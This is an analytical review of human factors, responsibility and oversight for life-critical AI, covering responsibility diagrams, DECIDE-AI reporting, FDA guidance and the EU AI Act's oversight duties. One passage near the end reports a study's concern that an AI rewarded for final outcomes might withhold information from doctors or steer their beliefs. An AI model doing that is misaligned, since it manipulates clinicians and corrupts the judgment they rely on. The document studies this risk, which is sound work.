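A responsibility gap arises when nobody had enough control over an outcome to be held responsible for it. Dennis Thompson described a different problem in 1980, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Ryan and colleagues cite two of his later examples, the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. In such cases, some people unfairly escape blame and others receive too much. Thompson recommended setting up bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations.

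Machine learning increases the number of people and organizations that contribute to a system. A hospital's model may depend on records that many clinics collected over several years, free software written by strangers, and another company's computers. After an accident, each contributor can truthfully say that the model would have been safe if somebody else had done a better job.

The framework shows where both problems arise but doesn't solve either by itself. Porter and colleagues write that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless responsibility "can simply evaporate". Matthias and his critics disagree about whether it can. The York conditions for moral responsibility include control and foresight, much as Matthias's do. If nobody at the manufacturer could have foreseen the ship's failure, and every other actor had done their job, the diagram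 would show an AI's omission with no person or institution morally responsible for the deaths.

Listing institutions as actors lets an investigator record that a company made a bad decision before finding out who in the company made it, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands either. The researchers hold that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. If no member had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame, it is hard to see how the company could.

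The framework can be more useful before an accident than after one. If a diagram shows that nobody has the job of cleaning the cameras, the owner can assign that job to someone. This reduces the risk of a collision and makes someone answerable for dirty lenses. The diagram helps only if someone with the authority to assign the job acts on it.

Ryan and colleagues argue against leaving responsibility gaps alone, although some philosophers think gaps can be good. They cite Munch's argument that a gap can spare people unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve them of a burden. They reply that clear roles also protect people from unfair blame and help investigators learn from mistakes. Their reply is persuasive for life-critical AI, where people have little reason to fix a fault if nobody has to answer for it.

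### Could the AI itself be responsible?

Porter and colleagues rule out at the start the option of filling a gap by holding the AI responsible. Their legal argument is strong, since no legal system treats an AI as a person. Their moral argument is brief. They note that other philosophers have pointed to AI's lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding, but they argue instead that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they "cannot choose not to act as they do".

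The paper needs to explain what makes a human choice voluntary and a language model's refusal not voluntary, but it doesn't. A model can refuse a request, which looks like choosing not to act. One could argue that its training determined the refusal, but someone could also say that genes and upbringing determine what people do.

The assumption makes little practical difference for now. An AI can't pay compensation, and punishing it would do nothing for the victims. Even if an AI shared the blame, this wouldn't excuse the company that sold it. Ryan and colleagues mention a proposal to program AI systems to be responsible, but add that nobody yet knows how to do it.

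### From diagrams to safety cases

The ship example is complicated even though the researchers left out regulators, legislators and certification bodies, and assumed that one manufacturer had built the whole ship. An accident with ten actors, twenty occurrences and four senses of responsibility would have 800 possible combinations. Most would be irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which, and a careless or biased investigator could leave out the most important one. Porter and colleagues reply that people have to start somewhere and can study one part of a diagram at a time.

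Some of the same researchers have tried the method on more realistic cases. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2025) propose putting responsibility diagrams in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. They first draw a diagram of the planned roles, then a second that uses words from hazard analysis, such as "late" or "insufficient", to mark where a role might fail.

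The researchers applied the framework to a tool, still in development, that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications in the next six months. The records of poorer patients have more missing values, so the tool may be less accurate for them. Using the diagrams, the researchers traced the problem to the clinics that keep the records and the developers who prepare the data, and added tasks that would reduce its effect.

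They also changed the framework's basis for moral responsibility from blame and praise to answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to justify what they did. Whether the person deserves blame depends on the answer. They made the change after concluding, from their own experience and discussions with practitioners, that blame and praise were too "condemnatory" for safety work, where people need to report mistakes without fear.

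Companies might still use the diagrams to protect themselves. Ryan and colleagues expect lawyers to consult a safety case after an accident, so a developer has a reason to write down that the doctor or driver will catch any error. The criteria for fair roles should rule out that assignment if the person can't realistically catch the errors, but the developer may apply the criteria itself. An independent assessor who understands human factors would be a better judge.

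One application reanalyses the Tempe crash from published reports, and the other considers hypothetical failures of the diabetes tool. Neither was part of an official investigation. They show that the York researchers can use the method, but not that other people would reach better or more consistent conclusions with it. Researchers could test this by giving several teams of investigators the same accident file, teaching the method to half of the teams, and comparing which actors each team identified and how far the teams agreed.

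## Standards and laws that require human-factors work

Journal editors, regulators and laws now call for some human-factors work, from a paragraph of description to a test with representative users. A developer can ignore the York researchers' advice to give people only roles they can fulfil, but these demands are harder to ignore. An editor asks how doctors used the software, a regulator decides whether the company can sell it, and the law is backed by fines.

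### DECIDE-AI: reporting what the users did

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, in which a system first affects the care of a small number of patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) explains that other guidelines covered laboratory tests and large trials but not the stage in between, when researchers can still find problems that appear when people use the system, before committing to a large trial.

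The team used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals, see how the group rated them, and rate them again. The 151 experts came from 18 countries and 20 groups, including human-factors specialists, psychologists, ethicists, engineers, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives. They began with 54 proposed items. After two rounds, a panel of 16 met online in June 2021 and kept only the items that at least 80% of its members supported. The final list has 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 parts, and 10 that would suit almost any study. About a dozen of the 28 parts concern users, workflow or human factors.

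| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited and trained the users, and what experience the users had |
| Workflow | When the AI gave its output, who made the final decision and how, and what changed in the usual process |
| Use | How often people used the AI, and whether they used it as intended |
| Agreement | How far users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and when it changed their minds |
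| Human factors | The methods, the results of a usability evaluation, and how users' performance changed with practice |

The experts also agreed to treat users as participants in a study, alongside patients. Only 13 doctors took part in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result.

The checklist leaves out trust and interpretability because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either. It covers agreement with the AI but doesn't separate correct advice from incorrect advice. Two clinicians could therefore show the same level of agreement even if one was much better at judging when to follow the AI, as in the first section's example. A team can also describe a poor usability test in full, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist doesn't make a study good.

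Published studies have often left out AI-specific details. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the 28 AI-specific parts, and none cited DECIDE-AI. Ten of them had come out by May 2022, when the guideline appeared, so they could hardly have followed it. The nine later studies averaged 8.4 of the AI-specific parts, about the same as the 8.5 for the earlier ones, though researchers had probably finished some of the later studies before they could have read the guideline.

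The scores may also exaggerate the problem. The reviewers counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, and at least one of the 19 only compared algorithms on eye scans. A study in which no doctor used the AI has no users to describe. Some studies may therefore have scored low because nobody had yet tested the AI with doctors, not because they left out the results.

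Later-stage research has a similar gap. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked trial reports against CONSORT-AI, the equivalent checklist for randomised trials. Nearly all stated what the AI was for, but only 33.8% fully covered the item on human-AI interaction and only 36.5% fully covered the item on error analysis.

### Tests with representative users

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its main guidance on human factors, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (current edition August 2026), recommends how manufacturers can make devices safe for the intended users, uses and surroundings. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *Human factors considerations*, developers usually test early designs to find dangers, then run a final test in which representative users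 use the device in simulated real conditions. Developers should also prefer a safer design or an alarm to instructions and training. The Volvo experiment, in which instructions didn't prevent crashes, supports this preference.

A second guidance document, which the agency began to apply on 1 August, covers how much of this work a manufacturer should send in when it asks to market a device. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sorts submissions into three categories:

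- Category 1 is mainly for a modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labelling. The manufacturer sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 is for a device that is new or has changed in one of those ways, but doesn't call for new test results. There may be no new or affected "critical tasks" (those where a mistake could cause serious harm), or the interface may be simple and familiar. The manufacturer explains its reasoning.
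- Category 3 is for a device with critical tasks that do call for new test results. The manufacturer sends a full report, including a test of the final design with users.

At a town hall in July, agency staff gave the example of a company that improves the algorithm in its AI software for detecting gut lesions but leaves the screen unchanged. The staff put this change in Category 1, and two short paragraphs are enough.

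That makes sense if human factors covers only the screen and the buttons, but doctors also learn where a model tends to fail. In the first section's example, a more accurate update led to worse decisions because the clinician had adapted to the old version's errors, even though the interface hadn't changed. FDA staff added that the three categories affect only what a company submits, not the standard of testing. The company may therefore still need to test the update with doctors, but the agency wouldn't routinely see the results.

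The consultancy Emergo by UL (2023) lists the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), among those that accept IEC 62366-1, an international standard for designing and testing medical devices around their users.

The two agencies also share a principle that goes beyond usability, which is to focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team. It is the seventh of ten principles for devices that use machine learning, which the agencies set out with Health Canada in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, published the current version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes it as practically identical to the original.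 Under the current version, developers should assess the team "rather than just the device in isolation" and consider users' skills, their understanding of the model's limits, overreliance and foreseeable misuse.

This is the human-factors question from the first section, and a developer who took it seriously would have to run something like the Penda trials. But the principle sets no method for measuring a team's performance and no minimum standard for it. A developer could claim to follow it after either a simulated test with a dozen doctors or a randomised trial with thousands of patients.

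Even a good test before sale will miss some problems. The forum's newest draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), lists the risks of over-reliance, under-reliance, verification fatigue and "de-learning of clinical knowledge", and warns that they may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. For example, finding out whether a nurse loses a skill over two years takes monitoring in the hospital, which the draft also recommends.

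All this applies only to software that falls under a medical device regulator, and Penda's tool in Kenya did not.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring human oversight by law. Its AI Act imposes the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

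The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as amended to July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

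The deployer's main duty comes from Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and asylum decisions. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

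Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find its treatment of the bias lopsided. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make people aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. A provider might also do no more than put a notice on the screen. They read the word "effectively" as requiring more, and argue that a hospital should share the duty for the causes it controls. Their reading is reasonable, but no court has had the chance to adopt it.

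Awareness would be hard to enforce in any case. Nobody can tell from one wrong decision that a doctor deferred to the machine, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Proving it usually takes many decisions, and the correct answer may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could check time stamps for signs of inattention. For example, a doctor who approved forty recommendations in two minutes probably didn't examine them.

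The article also mentions only over-reliance on AI, not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might respond by making people too doubtful of the AI. At Penda, where clinicians often ignored good advice, a warning about automation bias could have led them to ignore more of it.

### Does a duty to oversee give anyone control?

Critics also argue more broadly that lawmakers treat human supervision as a fix for any problem with an AI system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the complaint that people stop worrying about an AI once somebody is checking it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is no evidence that oversight works.

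Adding a human check doesn't reliably make a good AI system safer. The meta-analysis of human-AI experiments found that combining the two tends to help when the person performs better alone than the AI does, and to hurt when the AI performs better. The experiments provide less evidence about the other purpose of Article 14, which is to let somebody stop a system that has plainly gone wrong.

The duty can also shift blame onto a nurse if the check fails. The provider identifies a safeguard for the hospital to carry out, and the hospital assigns it to the nurse. After an accident, the provider and the hospital can both say that a trained person was in charge, which puts the nurse in the moral crumple zone.

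Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to appoint a supervisor who has competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave the job to an untrained nurse, or to one whom doctors could overrule, would be breaking the law. This is better than a rule that only requires a human to make the final decision.

How much protection it offers depends on the less specific words. Uber could have claimed that its operator at Tempe had training and authority, but she lacked a colleague, a timely alert and a job that people can do reliably for hours. A court could count these as "necessary support", or find that nobody could "effectively" oversee a car that gave a fifth of a second's warning. But the two articles don't mention time to react or a manageable workload, whereas the European aviation regulator suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic.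 Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result in only one field, the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, with exceptions for policing and border control, and it has no such rule for medicine.

Technical standards could fill in the details. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence. They would also accept a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. In the meantime, authorities can offer advice, as Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, does in its *Human oversight guideline*.

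### Binding rules and evidence of safety

Few of these requirements are binding, and the binding ones are mostly the least specific about how people use AI.

| Requirement | Who has to act | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Researchers | Voluntary, unless a journal insists on it |
| US Quality Management System Regulation | Makers of certain devices, who must validate their designs and document changes | Binding |
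| The two FDA guidance documents | Device makers | Recommendations |
| IEC 62366-1 | Device makers | A standard that regulators widely accept |
| Principle on the human-AI team | Device makers | Guidance |
| 2026 draft framework on AI in medical devices | Device makers | A draft that describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers | Law, but the high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |

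The FDA states in an earlier edition of its main guidance that the document binds neither the agency nor the public. But a company that wants permission to sell a device still has good reason to send what the reviewers recommend.

It is much less clear whether any of this prevents injuries. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that reporting guidelines improve published reports, which helps readers judge a system but affects patient safety only indirectly. The FDA says it believes its recommendations will enable manufacturers to reduce risks. That is plausible, since a test with users can expose a confusing alarm before it reaches a hospital, but the FDA's belief doesn't show that risks have fallen. Comparing devices with and without submitted user tests would prove little, because the agency asks for tests on the riskier devices.

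The EU duties haven't started, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The postponement leaves time to collect a baseline. Hospitals could record now how often clinicians follow correct and incorrect advice, how long they take over each decision, and how often patients come to harm, then repeat the measurements after August 2028. If some countries enforced the rules earlier or more strictly than others, researchers could compare them and have a better chance of separating the law's effect from the effect of better models.

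## What hinders collaboration between the disciplines

Regulators and lawmakers now ask for work that human-factors specialists know how to do, but most of the teams described so far listed none. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about the wider problem of why so little of their field's research involves people at all.

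The researchers recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts both engineers and social scientists. They found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93 participants, 32 did technical work such as training and testing models, 26 did sociotechnical work such as psychology, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy and ethics. The last group was too small for most of the statistical comparisons.

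The survey defined human research broadly as collecting data directly from people, through methods such as interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents rated how often they did such research, how much they would use it, how much they worked with other disciplines, and what hindered them.

### Who collaborates, and who values research with people

Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Every group rated the value of human research higher than how often they did it.

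The size of that second gap means little because the two ratings used different scales. Respondents rated how often they used a method from "never" to "always", and its value from "definitely not" to "definitely". A researcher who would definitely use interviews might need them only once every few years, so her ratings would show a gap even if she already did as many as she wanted. Calling a method useful in a survey also takes no effort.

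Another part of the survey asked how useful various methods would be against four risks. The risk closest to life-critical AI was that biased tools would influence medical, judicial and hiring decisions. Some methods involved people, such as testing whether a more transparent AI makes a human judge fairer, and others didn't, such as running the AI on standard datasets. For serious, current risks like this one, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that involve people 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, but they still preferred the methods that involve people, so contempt for such evidence doesn't explain why they rarely collaborate.

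### Time, money and access

Respondents also rated how much each barrier had affected them. The table shows their answers converted to the researchers' scale, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier to human research | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
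| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Doubts about its usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Ethics review | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Worries about publication | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Worries about career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Lack of time came first among the obstacles in the survey, but people partly choose how to spend their time. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, because a few months' work on a benchmark produces a good result and the project is then finished. It is also easier to report a lack of time in a survey than to say that one would rather do something else.

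Research with human participants can cost far more than computational work. One interviewee had a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience study of people working with AI, estimated at 300,000 US dollars, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under 1,000 dollars. These are two people's estimates for very different projects, and the second probably leaves out salaries, so they don't establish a typical cost ratio. Many of the experiments on explanations used online volunteers and must have cost far less than the neuroscience study. Two other interviewees said their laboratories gave them enough money.

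Developers update models faster than researchers can test them with people. A hospital trial can take more than a year from recruitment to publication, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. This is a good reason not to repeat a full trial for every update, but a weaker one for avoiding human research altogether, because findings about people stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. Bainbridge's account of why operators struggle to monitor a reliable machine is more than forty years old and still helps to explain the Tempe crash.

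Interviewees who worked on health had trouble reaching medical specialists and patients. Students and online workers are easier to recruit, but results from them may not apply to doctors. One interviewee who needed people with very specific qualifications had to recruit several times because of fraudulent respondents. Studies in real workplaces depend on building partnerships, and another interviewee said this could take ten times as long and result in a smaller study. These difficulties help explain why the Rutgers team in the DARPA programme tested its explanations on only eight medical participants.

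Ethics review bothered technical researchers more than sociotechnical ones, who rated it 0.7. The rules are much the same for both, so some of the burden probably comes from unfamiliarity, which training could reduce. Many companies and non-profit organisations have no ethics board to apply to. A manager at one non-profit gets around this by funding fellowships for university students, who can use their university's board.

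Publication and career worries scored low on average but mattered greatly to a few junior researchers. One worked between theoretical AI and human-computer interaction, which have incompatible publishing norms. She also feared that if she studied people, her theoretical colleagues would dismiss the work as "woman" research. Several interviewees had supervisors who opposed or undervalued such work. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A student in that position is unlikely to invite a human-factors specialist onto the project.

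### Fair doubts and prejudices

Some researchers avoid human studies because they have read bad ones. One interviewee who works on policy called existing trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". A philosopher objected to how studies measure trust. Both complaints fit the evidence in earlier sections, such as the missing comparison in the Rutgers X-ray study and the shortage of healthcare studies that measure trust calibration.

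Other objections had more to do with taste or status. Some researchers disliked the "messiness" of data about people, and one said such work lacked prestige among colleagues. A technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, was easier to manipulate than numbers. The suspicion is partly fair, since whoever writes up an interview chooses which quotations to print. But numbers can be manipulated too, and another technical researcher complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness.

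A small qualitative study can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, though it can't show how common the problem is. At Duke, interviews with fifteen nurses and doctors revealed that some nurses were waiting for more results before they phoned about an alert, a delay that no accuracy score would have shown.

Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", their term for including people superficially so that a study looks valid. If conferences or funders required human research without helping researchers to do it well, a team could ask ten doctors whether they liked an explanation and report that clinicians had evaluated the system. Bo and colleagues don't say how to tell such a study from a modest but honest one. A reasonable test is whether the result could have counted against the system. Satisfaction ratings probably couldn't show that an explanation fails, but asking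 the same doctors to look for planted errors could.

The survey has limits as a guide to life-critical AI. Its respondents worked on AI safety and ethics in general, and only seven were in industry. It also covered research with people, which is much broader than human factors. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more sympathetic to such research than most. Bo and colleagues, who all do research with people, infer that the real divisions are larger than those they measured. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it has no data on people who didn't respond.

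### What a mixed workshop found missing

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez et al., 2026) draws on a two-day workshop in September 2025. The workshop's 70 participants came from 43 institutions in eight countries, split roughly evenly between machine learning and the social sciences.

The paper argues that the usual way of training a model on human preferences is too narrow, because it rewards single answers that people like. A person's trust and reliance change as they work with a system. The researchers therefore want training to maximise

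E[ Σ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ ; history) ]

where xₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is what the person does, aₜ is what the AI does, and r is a reward that also depends on everything that has happened between them so far. The sum covers the whole series of exchanges, and E is the average over the ways it could unfold. Suppose a model tells a doctor that it is unsure and that she should examine the patient again. She may like that answer less than a confident diagnosis, but it could lead to better decisions over the following month. Machine learning researchers can optimise the formula once they have r, but defining r and predicting h require knowledge of how people work.

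The barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. They also said that much of the useful evidence comes from systems in real use, and private companies hold that data. They wanted standard measures, shared datasets and studies that follow people for longer.

The complaint about theory may partly reflect a lack of contact between the disciplines. Human-factors researchers have studied trust in automation for decades, and the paper cites Bainbridge as well as Lee and See. But its list of fields to learn from includes human-computer interaction, cognitive science and organisational psychology, and leaves out human factors. The paper mentions human factors when it considers the objection that dividing work between people and AI is workflow design, and so belongs to human factors and similar fields. Chen and colleagues reply that a model's behaviour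 changes what users attend to and when they check, so its training can't be separated from the workflow. The first section's example of an updated model that was more accurate but led to worse decisions supports their reply.

They acknowledge that their proposal also raises an ethical problem. An AI rewarded for the final outcome might learn to withhold information or steer the doctor's beliefs because that improves the results. How much steering is acceptable is a question for ethicists as well as engineers.

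### When specialists join, and what they can decide

A company can employ human-factors specialists and still keep them out of important decisions. *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten human-factors experts and engineers at Swedish automotive companies. Under older methods, human-factors research came before development and fed into written requirements. Many companies now use agile development, in which small teams work in short cycles and settle requirements as they go. A specialist outside the team can easily miss when the team makes a decision.

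Most interviewees said that human-factors experts had little or no direct contact with the developers of automated driving. One company had tried placing an interface expert in every team but didn't have enough of them. Tests with drivers were expensive and too slow for the short development cycles. Most interviewees also said that human-factors expertise was used mainly for the interface between driver and car.

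Limiting human factors specialists to the interface leaves out the car's own behaviour. *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of collision avoidance, where the car must brake early enough to prevent a crash but not so often that it annoys the driver. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed emergency braking. A specialist who worked only on the operator's tablet would have had no say in that decision.

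For the second study, the researchers interviewed 13 people at 12 companies. Interviewees mostly agreed that it helps if somebody is clearly responsible for the human-factors requirements, but they disagreed about who that should be. One company had hired a product owner (the person who sets a team's priorities) who spent half their time on user experience. Another interviewee thought no separate group could do the job, because everybody could have an opinion on it. According to the researchers, specialists inside a team have more influence on decisions but may see only one part of the car, while outside specialists can reach many teams but have less influence. A company could combine the two by placing a few specialists in safety-critical teams and letting a central group delay a release. Neither study measured whether any arrangement made cars safer.

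Healthcare seems to be behind other industries in its use of human factors. Awad, Begg and colleagues (2026), in *Human factors methods for designing safe health information technology*, interviewed 21 human-factors experts, 14 in health and 7 in industries such as aviation and transport. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023 and covered health software in general rather than AI. Experts outside health described an "early human factors analysis" as their first step. They meet the operators, find out who will use the system and for what, identify the main dangers, and plan the human-factors work for the rest of the project. The health experts also began by studying the workplace, but none used that term, and only the experts outside health mentioned methods for measuring workload. Those methods would suit tools like Sepsis Watch and AI Consult, whose designers had to decide how many alerts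 a person could handle.

Awad and colleagues suggest teaching some of these methods to system designers where specialists are scarce. This would spread basic skills, but a designer who has taken a short course may not recognise a problem that needs an expert, and has less reason to report that the design is poor.

Clinicians, too, often join AI projects late. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study of cancer care, most participants reported few chances to help design the AI tools they used. They believed that earlier involvement would have let them correct some of the tools' shortcomings. *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice* drew on 13 interviews and identified a lack of multidisciplinary collaboration as one of six main themes. Its interviewees included an ethicist and a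 legal expert, but nobody with a human-factors job title.

Joining early is sensible because changing a plan takes less work than rebuilding a product, but the support for it is mostly the opinions of people who would like to join earlier. The method that Cohen and colleagues developed for intelligence analysts is one example of early involvement. A team of human-systems engineers and computer scientists sets target scores for trustworthiness before it chooses any features. But their experiment compared software built to meet high targets with a bare version, so it tested the effect of the features, not the effect of involving the team early.

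Researchers from other disciplines may also achieve little by joining early if they lack authority. DARPA included psychologists from the start, and its evaluation template called for a condition without explanations, yet the Rutgers X-ray study was published without that condition. At Duke, by contrast, the team acted on the social scientists' early findings and produced reports on individual cases for frontline staff.

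Comparing companies that involve specialists early with those that don't would probably exaggerate the benefit, since companies that do may also take safety more seriously in other ways. A large developer could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of its teams get a specialist in the first week and which get one just before user testing. Researchers could then count how many serious problems each group found, how many it fixed, and how often users followed wrong advice from the finished products.
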